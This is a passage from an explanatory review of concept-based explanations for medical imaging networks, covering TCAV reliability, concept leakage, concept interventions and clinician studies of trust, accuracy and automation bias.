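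Nicolson and colleagues also examined a network that detects melanoma. Irregular signs raised its output for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and the TCAV scores were mostly consistent across layers. But the classifiers behind the vectors identified the clinical signs with only 60 to 75% accuracy, and vectors for opposite signs were often the most similar. For example, the vector for regular blood vessels was slightly similar to the one for irregular blood vessels and to no other. Both classifiers had used images without the sign as negative examples, so both vectors may partly represent "has visible vessels". Nicolson and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret these scores, even when they look sensible. They list the studies by Graziani, Yuksekgonul, Ghosh and their colleagues among those that could have benefited from checking for such overlaps.

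### Vectors that disagree between layers

The same concept can also have different effects at different layers. If f stands for the layers between two points in the network, the vectors v₁ and v₂ for a concept are equivalent only if, for every patient,

f(Φ₁ + v₁) = f(Φ₁) + v₂

Most networks replace negative values with zero after each layer. A step along v₁ may therefore change the result for one patient and have no effect for another, and no single v₂ can match both. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the equation can hold only if f is linear, apart from a component that repeats after each step of exactly v₁. A trained network is very unlikely to have that form.

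To find out how much the choice of layer matters, they scored the agreement between layers from 0 (half the layers show a positive effect and half a negative one) to 1 (all agree). The average was 0.84 for the artificial shapes and 0.87 for everyday photographs, so most results didn't depend heavily on the layer. But 23% of the scores for the shapes and 14% for the photographs were 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers showed the opposite effect to the rest. In the melanoma network, a ruler in the picture appeared to raise the output for melanoma when tested at one layer and to lower it when tested at a later one. The ruler classifiers were about equally accurate at both layers, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either result. Clough and colleagues ranked their heart measures at a single layer, and another layer might have given a different order.

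### Vectors that drift towards irrelevant features

The best weights for reading a concept need not point in the direction in which the concept moves a patient. Suppose, in another invented network, that weak pumping adds 1 to z1, and that the scanner adds the same random amount n to both numbers:

z1 = weak pumping + n

z2 = n

The difference z1 − z2 gives a perfect reading because n cancels out, so a classifier's concept vector is (0.71, −0.71). But weak pumping moves patients only along z1, in the direction (1, 0). If the network's output is z2, pumping has no effect on it and the sensitivity should be zero. The classifier's vector instead gives a sensitivity of −0.71, which wrongly implies that weak pumping lowers the output.

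Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose a "pattern" vector to avoid this:

pattern vector = covariance of Φ and c ÷ variance of c

For a yes-or-no concept, this is the average activation of patients with the concept minus that of patients without it. In the example it gives (1, 0), and the sensitivity is correctly zero. The formula can also be used for a measure on a scale, such as ejection fraction, though Pahde and colleagues tested only yes-or-no concepts. Drift can hide a real effect as well as create a false one. The sensitivity of zero for heart rate is therefore reliable only if a change in heart rate moves patients' activations along its concept vector.

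To test the idea, Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands and generated pictures of imaginary birds. They ran the same image through a network with and without the concept, such as the timestamp, to calculate the concept's true direction. In one network, the pattern vectors were closer to this direction than the classifiers' vectors were at all 13 convolutional layers on all three sets of images, although the classifiers were better at telling whether an image had the concept. A high R² therefore doesn't guarantee that a vector points in the concept's true direction.

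In the bird pictures, a single part such as the wing or beak identified each species, so an accurate network had to use it. The pattern vectors gave the most extreme TCAV scores possible for all three networks tested. The classifiers' vectors gave such scores for only one network and understated how much the other two depended on the part.

Pattern vectors don't separate concepts that occur together. If weakly pumping hearts are usually enlarged, the difference between the two averages also includes the enlargement. A regression may do better, because heart size doesn't improve its prediction once the pumping can be read directly.

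### When the concept proposer does the work

A flexible concept proposer may calculate a measure that the diagnostic network does not calculate. The early layers preserve most of the image, so a large enough model fitted to them could learn to outline the heart and work out the ejection fraction by itself. Even the simple classifiers that Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted to a prostate cancer network may have done part of the calculation, because the tumour grade was a simple function of two of the network's inputs.

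A researcher can check for this by fitting the same proposer to the raw scans, or to a copy of the network with random weights. If the proposer reads the measure equally well from either one, its success is not evidence of what the diagnostic network learned.

### Scores that carry the diagnosis

Leakage can make a concept look more important than it is. Suppose a bottleneck model gives a bone spur a score of 0.91 when arthritis is severe and 0.99 when it is mild. A radiologist would read both as "bone spur present", but the part of the model that makes the diagnosis can use the difference. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this kind of leakage as

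I(concept score; diagnosis) > I(true concept; diagnosis)

I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A score can also leak information about a different concept.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates leakage with artificial data whose concepts had no connection with the label. Bottleneck models that used concept scores between 0 and 1 still predicted the label accurately. When the scores could only be 0 or 1, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that even this restriction may not remove all leakage.

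Developers can easily miss leakage because it doesn't make predictions worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test for it that starts with the concepts whose true values are least correlated with the label. The test predicts the label from those concepts alone, once with the model's scores and once with the true values. If the model's scores predict the label better, they are leaking.

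But a model without leakage may still not use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more the concept scores revealed about the label than the true concepts did. Leakage was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. The ECBM had almost no leakage because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts.

Leakage could affect post-hoc explanations too. If a proposer reads ejection fraction from a late layer, it may pick up the network's prediction and give lower readings to patients the network predicts are ill. A surrogate fitted to those readings would then agree closely with the network even if the network made no use of how well the heart pumps. A researcher could test for this by replacing the readings with ultrasound measurements. A small drop in agreement would be normal, since the network may have estimated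 some patients' ejection fraction wrongly, but a large drop would suggest leakage.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful, because a list of concepts is rarely complete and a model restricted to it loses accuracy. On this view, leakage is benign if the model stays accurate and still improves when an expert corrects its concepts. That is a good argument for tolerating leakage in a model built to predict, but it helps less with explanation, because a doctor who sees a score of 0.91 for a bone spur can't tell how much of that score reflects bone spurs.

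### Control tests

The usual control for TCAV scores, comparison with random concepts, can rule out a meaningless vector but not a mislabelled one. For example, a vector for "red" that partly points towards triangles can pass because it is not random.

For a measure on a scale, a researcher can shuffle the labels, for example by giving each scan another patient's ejection fraction, and repeat the whole analysis. If the proposer can fit the shuffled values on the training scans, it is memorising them. The sensitivities from many shuffles also show how large an effect to expect by chance. The random values that Graziani and colleagues gave their images served a similar purpose. However, shuffling breaks the labels' link with chamber size as well as with pumping, so it can't show which of the two a vector represents.

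Examples that differ in only one respect are better, such as hearts of the same size with different ejection fractions. Where such patients are rare, researchers may be able to make the examples. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, cut small lesions out of annotated photographs of the retina and pasted them onto healthy ones. For comparison, they pasted healthy tissue in the same places, so that signs of pasting would not reveal which images had lesions. When the lesions in each example came from a single photograph, the classifiers did little better than chance. They did much better with five source photographs, and better still with ten. Corbetta and colleagues caution that a concept must be separable in this way to be useful, but that separability doesn't make the vector meaningful.

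A vector may also depend on something local, such as the scanner. A researcher can test this by fitting the vector at one hospital, then comparing the readings and sensitivities at another. Maksudov and colleagues fitted vectors for a partly collapsed lung to two collections of X-rays. The vectors were about 66 degrees apart, so they might well fail this test.

All these controls test the vector, but testing whether the network uses it requires changing the activations and observing the effect. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) treats this as a separate problem from finding the concept, and solves it by shifting the activations along the concept vector and rerunning the remaining layers. Singla and colleagues similarly replaced the values of selected units in their chest X-ray network.

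### Correcting a concept inside the network

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, let a user correct a concept in an ordinary network, much as a radiologist can in a bottleneck model. The method has three steps:

1. The researchers freeze the network and fit a concept proposer q to one layer, using a small set of labelled images.
2. A user supplies the correct concept values c′ for a patient. The program then searches for an activation Φ′ that is close to the patient's original activation Φ but from which the proposer would read c′.
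3. The program feeds Φ′ into the remaining layers, which produce a new prediction.

In the second step, the program minimises

λ × L(q(Φ′), c′) + d(Φ, Φ′)

L is the difference between the proposer's reading and the correct value, and d is the distance between the new activation and the old one. A larger λ puts more weight on matching the correction.

Suppose a cardiologist corrects the invented heart network's reading of ejection fraction for the patient at (2, 1) from 38% to 48%. The nearest point with the corrected reading is (1.2, 0.4), one step along the concept vector, and the probability of disease there falls from 0.73 to 0.48. With a small λ, the program would stop short of that point. For example, if L and d are both squared differences and λ is 0.01, it stops halfway, at a reading of 43% and a probability of 0.61. If the cardiologist corrected the heart rate instead, the probability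 would stay at 0.73, because the network doesn't use heart rate.

The researchers define a network's intervenability as the average improvement from such corrections:

intervenability = average of (prediction error before correction − prediction error after correction)

The test used 54,276 chest X-rays, one per patient, from a hospital in Boston. The network predicted whether an X-ray showed any abnormal finding. The concepts were 13 labels extracted from the radiologists' reports, such as an enlarged heart, a fracture or fluid around the lungs. Corrections should help a great deal here, because a patient with a fracture has an abnormal finding by definition. The table gives the area under the ROC curve before any corrections and the effect of making them.

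| Model | Reading the concepts | Predicting an abnormal X-ray | Did corrections help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.743 | 0.789 | No |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.744 | 0.765 | Yes, but less than after fine-tuning |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck | 0.707 | 0.801 | Slightly, not at all, or they did harm |
| Original network after fine-tuning | 0.744 | 0.808 | Yes |

The original network did not improve when given the right answers, perhaps because it relied little on these findings. Results were similar on a second collection, 49,408 X-rays from Stanford.

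The proposer could also be the cause, since it read the findings only moderately well, but the fine-tuning experiment makes this less likely. The researchers retrained only the layers after the edited one, using activations in which they had corrected a random half of the concepts. Corrections then improved the predictions, although the earlier layers and the editing method hadn't changed. The original later layers therefore probably made little use of the directions that the proposer found. But the retrained layers were trained on many edited activations and may have learned to recognise the edits themselves. Either way, an explanation of the fine-tuned network doesn't apply to the original.

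The test can give a positive result for an ordinary network. On photographs of animals, corrections improved predictions without fine-tuning, and helped more with a nonlinear proposer than with a linear one. A linear proposer can therefore miss something the network can use, which is a reason not to make the proposer too simple.

However, the answer depends on how the researchers set up the search, including their choice of λ. When they measured distance by the angle between activations instead of the straight-line distance, corrections to the animal network slightly reduced one measure of its accuracy. In an experiment with artificial data, a λ of 0.4 moved many activations well outside the region where the real ones lay, and the main experiments used 0.8. A network's response to an activation that no patient would produce may reveal little about how it processes data from real patients.

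A lack of improvement also doesn't necessarily indicate a problem. Correcting a concept's value changes nothing if the network had already predicted it correctly, and it shouldn't help if the concept is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

### Training a network to use a measure

If a network ignores a measure that it should use, a developer can retrain it. Corbetta and colleagues do this with LCRReg, which stands for latent concept representation regularisation. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

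loss = β × classification loss + α × concept penalty

One version of the penalty compares each activation with its projection onto the concept vectors, the closest point that can be reached by moving along those vectors alone:

concept penalty = 1 − cosine of the angle between the activation and its projection

The patient at (2, 1) in the invented heart network lies almost along the line of the ejection fraction vector, so the penalty is 0.02. The same patient lies at right angles to the heart rate vector, so the penalty for that vector is 1. Training with the ejection fraction vector would pull every patient's activation towards the line of that vector.

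The main training images need no concept labels, because the vectors come from the separate set of pasted examples. The penalty makes it harder for the layer to pass on anything but the concept. But it is the same at both ends of the line, so it doesn't teach the network which patients have the concept.

Corbetta and colleagues applied LCRReg to diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The network had to separate healthy from diseased eyes, and the concept was microaneurysms, an early sign of the disease. In one experiment, the team added artificial markers to the training photographs that matched the diagnosis, then swapped the markers in the test photographs. LCRReg hardly helped when the team chose its settings using photographs with the original markers, because that favored networks that relied on them. Networks trained with LCRReg were significantly more robust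 than the comparison networks when the settings came from an experiment on artificial shapes. In practice, a developer who doesn't know about a flaw in the data will probably choose the settings using data that contain it.

The team also trained networks on one collection of photographs without artificial markers and tested them on five others. The table gives their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for healthy and diseased eyes. Guessing would score 50%.

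| Model | Original collection | RLDR | IDRiD | DeepDR | DDR | EyePACS | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 96.8% | 52.1% | 68.7% | 55.8% | 57.2% | 52.1% | 57.2% |
| With LCRReg | 94.7% | 51.8% | 69.5% | 58.3% | 59.7% | 52.3% | 58.3% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck with residual | 96.4% | 54.1% | 69.0% | 62.3% | 60.4% | 53.1% | 59.8% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck with residual and LCRReg | 95.2% | 54.6% | 71.9% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 54.8% | 61.2% |

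LCRReg raised average accuracy on the outside collections by 1.1 points for the standard network and by 1.4 for the post-hoc bottleneck. The improvement was statistically significant but small compared with the drop of almost 40 points between the original collection and the others. LCRReg also lowered accuracy on the original collection by one or two points and had very little effect on a larger network. Better accuracy on the outside collections is only indirect evidence that a network has started to use microaneurysms. A direct test would compare its sensitivity to them before and after the training.

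A developer can also use a concept vector to make a network rely less on an irrelevant feature. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned their networks with a penalty equal to the square of the sensitivity, so that a step towards "timestamp" would no longer change the output. With the pattern vector, one network's accuracy rose from 54% to 73% on skin images with a timestamp but fell from 84% to 76% on those without one. The penalty had probably removed some useful information too.

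### Finding faults with an imperfect explanation

An explanation can be useful without being completely right. Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, argues that measuring how well a method explains a network may be impossible, and proposes measuring how much it helps with a specific task. One such task is finding faults. The thesis describes TextCAVs, concept vectors made from a written description without labelled images, which engineers can use to debug a chest X-ray network or to detect hidden triggers planted to make a network misbehave. Marcinkevičs (2024), in *Explore, Support, and Interact*, also lists debugging among the practical uses of explanations, which can reveal misleading associations and discrimination against disadvantaged groups.

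This defence works because a developer can check a suspected fault without relying on the explanation. If a concept vector suggests that a skin cancer network responds to timestamps, the developer can add a timestamp to 100 clean images and see whether the predictions change. If they don't, the developer has spent an afternoon on a false alarm.

An explanation that finds nothing wrong is harder to check. The network may still have a fault involving a concept that nobody tested, or the vector may have drifted away from the true direction, as it did for the bird networks. A developer can therefore use these methods to reject a network, but needs much stronger evidence to approve one.

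## Do these explanations help clinicians?

An explanation can be true of the network and still make no difference to the doctor who reads it. Researchers have looked for at least five kinds of benefit:

- **Understanding:** clinicians correctly work out what the explanation means.
- **Trust:** they become more willing to depend on the network.
- **Preference:** they choose this explanation over another.
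- **Diagnostic accuracy:** they are right about more patients.
- **Resistance to wrong advice:** they keep to a correct judgement when the network contradicts it. The opposite is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.

One of these outcomes can improve while another gets worse. Suppose a radiologist working alone diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, and a network diagnoses 85. Of the 15 patients the network gets wrong, the radiologist would have got 10 right. If an explanation persuades her to accept every output, she will be right about 85 patients. Her trust and accuracy will both have risen, but she will no longer reject any of the network's wrong advice. If the explanation instead showed her when to overrule the network, she could be right about 95. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the network is right about only 70 patients scanned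 on it, accepting every output will make her less accurate than working alone.

Understanding is also hard to measure by asking people. In a test described in the systematic review below, 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood a network's output better than they did.

### The review of May 2026

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched five databases up to 17 November 2025 and found 51 studies in which health professionals had evaluated explanations. Of these, 37 tested heatmaps or other methods that score parts of the input, 11 tested examples such as similar patients or altered images, and only six tested explanations based on concepts. The median number of clinicians per study was 10.

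Most developers never test their explanations with clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues excluded 90 papers after reading them in full because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, a survey, found that only 17 of 387 studies had evaluated their explanations rather than just presenting them.

The table gives the review's conclusions about the studies that measured each outcome explicitly, for instance with a rating scale or a count of correct diagnoses. It also includes a sixth outcome, whether clinicians considered the explanation useful in practice.

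| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations do best in studies that asked clinicians for their opinion and worst in studies that tested whether clinicians could reject a model's wrong answer. The last row includes only six studies, too few to put much weight on, but it is worrying that so few researchers have tested this.

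Some of the positive results for accuracy don't show how much the explanation helped, because they compare doctors who have both a prediction and an explanation with doctors who have neither. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the surgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the network's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heatmap. The review cites the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect, but 5.2 of those 6 points came from the prediction. The heatmap added only 0.8 points, or about seven of the 875 readings, which was not statistically significant. In the row for preference, a "positive" result means that clinicians clearly preferred one explanation to another, which they could do without finding either helpful.

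Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of the 51 studies, about 60%, at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk. They automatically gave the worst rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians, so the 60% is partly due to small sample sizes. The largest study, which is also the review's strongest evidence for explanations by example, had 118 participants, none of them medical experts. None of the studies measured whether patients fared better, and none followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learned when to trust the network.

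The review concludes that concepts and examples look more promising than heatmaps. It also says that both support diagnosis without making doctors complacent. For concepts, it cites a study of fetal ultrasound and a study of gastroenterologists, but neither study measured how well doctors diagnosed patients.

### Forty-six clinicians and twelve ultrasound images

Clinicians estimate a fetus's weight by measuring its head, abdomen and thigh bone on ultrasound. The measurements are reliable only if each image is a "standard plane", a view from the correct angle with certain landmarks visible. In *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a concept bottleneck model to judge whether an image is a standard plane. The model outlines the anatomical structures, then scores concepts such as symmetry, magnification and whether a clinician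 could place the measuring calipers correctly. It classifies the image from these scores.

The team showed 12 images to 46 clinicians from six Danish hospitals, who voted on whether the outlines and the concept scores were useful. Ud Din and colleagues quote figures for this study of 72.4% for the outlines and 75% for the concept scores.

| Clinicians | Found the outlines useful | Found the concept scores useful |
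|---|---|---|
| Fetal medicine specialists and sonographers (14) | 68.9% | 80.1% |
| Obstetricians (18) | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| Trainees (14) | 69.0% | 66.7% |
| All (46) | 72.4% | 75.0% |

Bashir and colleagues report that obstetricians were the most likely to find both kinds of feedback useful, but the specialists and sonographers gave the concept scores slightly more favourable votes. Trainees, who presumably have the most to learn from feedback on their scans, found the concept scores least useful.

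The explanations were often wrong. Two experts checked 120 images and agreed with the outlines in 83.3% of cases and with the concept scores in 74.2%. A clinician who spotted a wrong score could not correct it, although a bottleneck model would allow such corrections in principle.

Bashir and colleagues' study is the only study of concepts that the review rates at low risk of bias. The review also counts it as one of four studies that tested explanations in clinical practice, but the clinicians voted on still images. The team recorded new scans of 100 pregnant women to test the network, and did not test whether the feedback improved anyone's scans. The study is therefore good evidence that most clinicians like explanations of this kind, but it provides none about accuracy or automation bias.

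### Five gastroenterologists and a hidden fault

Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, gave a questionnaire to five experienced gastroenterologists with some knowledge of machine learning. It concerned a network that separates normal from abnormal images of the digestive tract, and covered several displays, including Grad-CAM heatmaps, TCAV scores for two concepts ("polyp" and "instrument"), and concept relevance propagation (CRP) heatmaps, which show where in the image the network found a given concept.

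In the questionnaire, these five doctors disagreed about which explanations they preferred, although Ud Din and colleagues report that they preferred concepts to heatmaps. One doctor preferred Grad-CAM, and another would use Grad-CAM to find abnormalities and CRP to characterise them. A third chose a table relating concepts to typical images, a fourth wanted Grad-CAM, CRP and TCAV together, and the fifth wanted no explanations during procedures. Three were positive about Grad-CAM, three about TCAV and two about CRP. Several said the information should be as simple as possible. Storås and colleagues conclude that the explanations are not ready for the clinic but could help developers.

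The study also shows why doctors' approval is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true. The TCAV scores indicated that polyps mattered to the network and instruments did not, as a gastroenterologist would expect, since doctors use instruments in both healthy and diseased bowels. But the CRP heatmaps suggested that the network treated instruments as a sign of a normal bowel. To test this, the researchers cut instruments out of some images and pasted them into others. The network's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 78.3% on abnormal images and rose from 94.9% to 96.7% on normal ones.

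So the network did respond to instruments, although TCAV had not detected this. One participant had thought the TCAV scores useful for assessing whether the network used the right patterns. Three of the five doctors disliked the display that pointed to the fault.

### Radiologists and prostate scans

The best evidence that concepts can improve accuracy comes from prostate MRI. Radiologists grade suspicious areas with PI-RADS, a scoring system that lists the features to look for. In *Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI*, Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2023) explained a network's classifications in terms of such features. Ud Din and colleagues report that the study's seven readers understood the explanations, trusted them and scored lesions more accurately.

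In the same field, Gulum, Trombley and colleagues tested heatmaps in two studies, each with ten clinicians. In the first (2022), heatmaps did not help the clinicians detect lesions. In the second (2024), radiologists found heatmaps hard to understand, did not trust them and saw no clinical use for them, mainly because the heatmaps marked the wrong places.

Ud Din and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. They may well be right, but the studies differ in other ways. Gulum and colleagues asked readers to find lesions, whereas Hamm and colleagues measured how accurately readers scored them. Hamm and colleagues' explanations were also interactive, so the interaction may have helped readers, rather than the concepts. And a heatmap that marks the wrong place may mean that the network relied on the wrong part of the image,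 in which case the radiologists were right not to trust it.

Hamm and colleagues suggest, in a passage quoted by the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, that PI-RADS features could help radiologists notice obvious mistakes by the network. This would help radiologists resist wrong advice, but Hamm and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

### Concepts for dermatologists and pathologists

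The review's list of 51 studies omits some relevant ones. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that distinguishes melanomas from moles and explains its classifications in dermatologists' own terms. The study tested the system in three phases, measuring dermatologists' accuracy, confidence and trust. Its explanations closely matched the dermatologists' own. Compared with a conventional system, it significantly increased the dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system.

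Chanda and colleagues emphasise gains in dermatologists' confidence and trust, but neither is necessarily good for patients. A dermatologist should become more confident when the diagnosis is right and less confident when it is wrong, and an average over all cases can't show whether this happened. An eye-tracking follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), also reports improved accuracy, which is more relevant to patients.

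Pathologists have used concepts to control an algorithm rather than to explain it. A pathologist who is unsure about a biopsy may search past cases for similar tissue, but the search algorithm may not judge similarity the way the pathologist does. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making* (2019) describes tools that let pathologists specify which kind of similarity matters, for example by asking for more of a particular concept. In two evaluations, pathologists found the retrieved images more useful for diagnosis, trusted the algorithm more and preferred the tools to a traditional interface, and their diagnoses were no less accurate.

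The pathologists also changed the tools' search settings to test how the algorithm worked and to tell its errors from their own, which is relevant to automation bias. A doctor who reads a fixed list of reasons cannot experiment like this.

Few of these explanations contained clinical measures in the strict sense. Polyps and instruments are either present or absent, and the ultrasound scores describe the quality of the image rather than the health of the fetus. Singh, Brima and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, come closer. They explain a network's diagnosis of dementia partly with the volume and thickness of brain regions. Each value becomes a W-score:

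W = (measured value − expected value) ÷ standard deviation among healthy people

The expected value is adjusted for the patient's age, sex and brain size, and for the strength of the scanner's magnet. Suppose a region has a volume of 2.6 millilitres, the expected volume is 3.4 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The W-score is then −2, which means the region is unusually small for this patient. The score relates the measurement to a normal range, which clinicians have asked for in interviews. However, separate software measured the brain regions directly from the scan, not from the network's latent space. Singh and colleagues asked four radiologists and two neurologists whether the explanations would be useful for examining patients. Their opinions can help improve the design but cannot show whether doctors who use it make better diagnoses.

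### Explanations that did not improve decisions

Several of the more careful studies found no benefit or some harm. The table lists four from the review and one on fetal age that the review does not include. None of these five studies tested concept-based explanations.

| Task | Clinicians | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 on chest X-rays, in a working emergency department | 45 | Heatmap | Doctors did not change their diagnoses |
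| Grading brain tumours on MRI | 35 | Heatmap | No significant gain over the prediction alone |
| Diagnosing breast cancer | 28 | Tumour location and confidence | Accuracy fell as detail increased |
| Diagnosis by orthopaedists | 16 | Coloured heatmap | No gain over the prediction alone |
| Estimating fetal age from ultrasound | 10 | Similar training images | No significant gain over the prediction alone |

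The emergency department study by Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) is valuable because the doctors were treating real patients. Ud Din and colleagues report that the network was accurate but that the doctors' diagnoses stayed the same. The doctors saw the prediction and the heatmap together, so the result is only weak evidence about heatmaps in particular. They may have ignored the whole tool or learned nothing new from it, and a better explanation would not help in either case. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that a heatmap tool for grading narrowed neck arteries significantly improved diagnoses at three centres.

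In the breast cancer study by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025), clinicians first saw the network's output with a simple confidence score, then a map of the tumour's location, then a more detailed map with confidence values. As the detail increased, they found the system harder to understand and their diagnoses became less accurate, while their trust did not change. An explanation in clinical measures could easily cause the same problems. A list of fifteen measures, each with a value, a typical error and a sensitivity, gives a doctor 45 numbers to read.

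### Ten clinicians who reacted differently

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), the fetal age study, shows how much an average can leave out. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. They assessed 65 images in each of three rounds, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first round, saw the network's estimate in the second, and saw both the estimate and an explanation in the third. The explanation consisted of training images with regions that resembled parts of the new image, on the principle of "this looks like that".

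The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the network's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation. Only the first drop was statistically significant. The network's average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied its estimates.

To measure how far each participant followed the network, Nicolson and colleagues calculated

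weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − network's estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 24 weeks, the network estimates 30 and she settles on 28, the weight of advice is (24 − 28)/(24 − 30) = 0.67. A value of 0 means she kept her first estimate, and a value of 1 means she adopted the network's. The average was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, which is not a significant difference.

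The team counted reliance as appropriate if a participant moved towards the network's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, or did not move towards it when it wasn't closer. In the example, the sonographer was right to move if the fetus was 29 weeks old, but relied on the network too much if it was 25 weeks old. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. With explanations, participants ignored estimates better than their own about twice as often as they followed worse ones.

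Explanations reduced the error of six participants, by up to 7.1 days, and increased that of the other four, by up to 4.6 days. The participant whose error grew most wrote that it had been interesting to see how the AI reached its conclusions. Participants who considered the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew in advance, such as age, experience or attitude to AI, predicted who would improve.

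Trust did not rise either. On a five-point scale, average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" from 2.5 to 3.1. Neither change was statistically significant. In the abstract of a thesis that includes this experiment, Nicolson writes that explanations can reduce trust and performance if they do not match the user's own reasoning. The published paper offers the mismatch only as a hypothesis, based partly on comments from participants who found the explanations confusing.

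The hypothesis still matters here because it is an argument for clinical measures. Sonographers normally work out a fetus's age by measuring its head and consulting a growth chart. Nicolson and colleagues point out that clinicians are used to measurements and landmarks, whereas the explanations in the study relied on visual resemblance. If this mismatch was the problem, an explanation based on head circumference should have worked better, but the study did not include one.

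### When the network is wrong

Explanations in familiar terms could make automation bias worse, because a wrong prediction sounds more reasonable when it comes with a medical reason. The closest test of this in the review is by Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024). Six clinicians saw scores for medical attributes, which are much like concepts, and typical example images. According to Ud Din and colleagues, these explanations made the clinicians more confident in the network's predictions, both right and wrong. The study is too small to settle the question, but its result does not support the idea that concepts protect doctors from a network's mistakes.

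A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions about mammograms from 92 radiologists, some of whom received wrong suggestions from an AI. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical attributes made the radiologists less likely to rely on the wrong suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left this experiment out of their main analysis because people had designed the explanations by hand. That is hardly a weakness for studying automation bias, because it means the explanations' failure to help cannot be due to a method interpreting a network poorly.

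Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) tested ten clinicians with a model that predicts which patients need to go to hospital, and deliberately included cases the model had got wrong. The clinicians agreed with the model 86% of the time, but the review reports this figure in one place for the wrong cases and in another for the model's predictions in general. Agreeing with 86% of the model's mistakes would be alarming, while agreeing with 86% of all its predictions might be sensible if it was usually right. The explanations included SHAP values and decision rules, but not concepts.

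Doctors may not examine an explanation more carefully when they need to. In an eye-tracking study by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), also described in the review, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

One advantage of a clinical measure over a heatmap is that a doctor can check it. If the explanation gives an ejection fraction of 38% and an ultrasound scan shows 60%, the cardiologist has a good reason to doubt the prediction. But this check helps only when the network has misread the measure. Suppose the ejection fraction is 38% because the patient has an inherited muscle disease, and the network wrongly predicts coronary artery disease. The explanation "low ejection fraction" is true of the patient and may correctly describe what the network relied on, yet it makes the wrong diagnosis more convincing.

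The two studies in the review that reduced automation bias changed how doctors used the advice. Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) showed 16 clinicians similar past cases instead of marking the image to justify a prediction. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, and the clinicians did not become complacent. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) gave ten clinicians evidence both for and against a diagnosis. The clinicians diagnosed more accurately than when they were given a single prediction, and their trust better matched how reliable the advice was.

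Neither study used concepts, but concept sensitivities can be positive or negative, so an interpreter could supply evidence for and against a diagnosis with little extra work. For the patient with the inherited disease, it could show that the weak pumping raised the predicted risk of coronary disease and that the evenly moving heart wall lowered it. The cardiologist would then have a reason to consider another diagnosis, provided that the network had encoded the wall's movement and that someone had included it among the measures.
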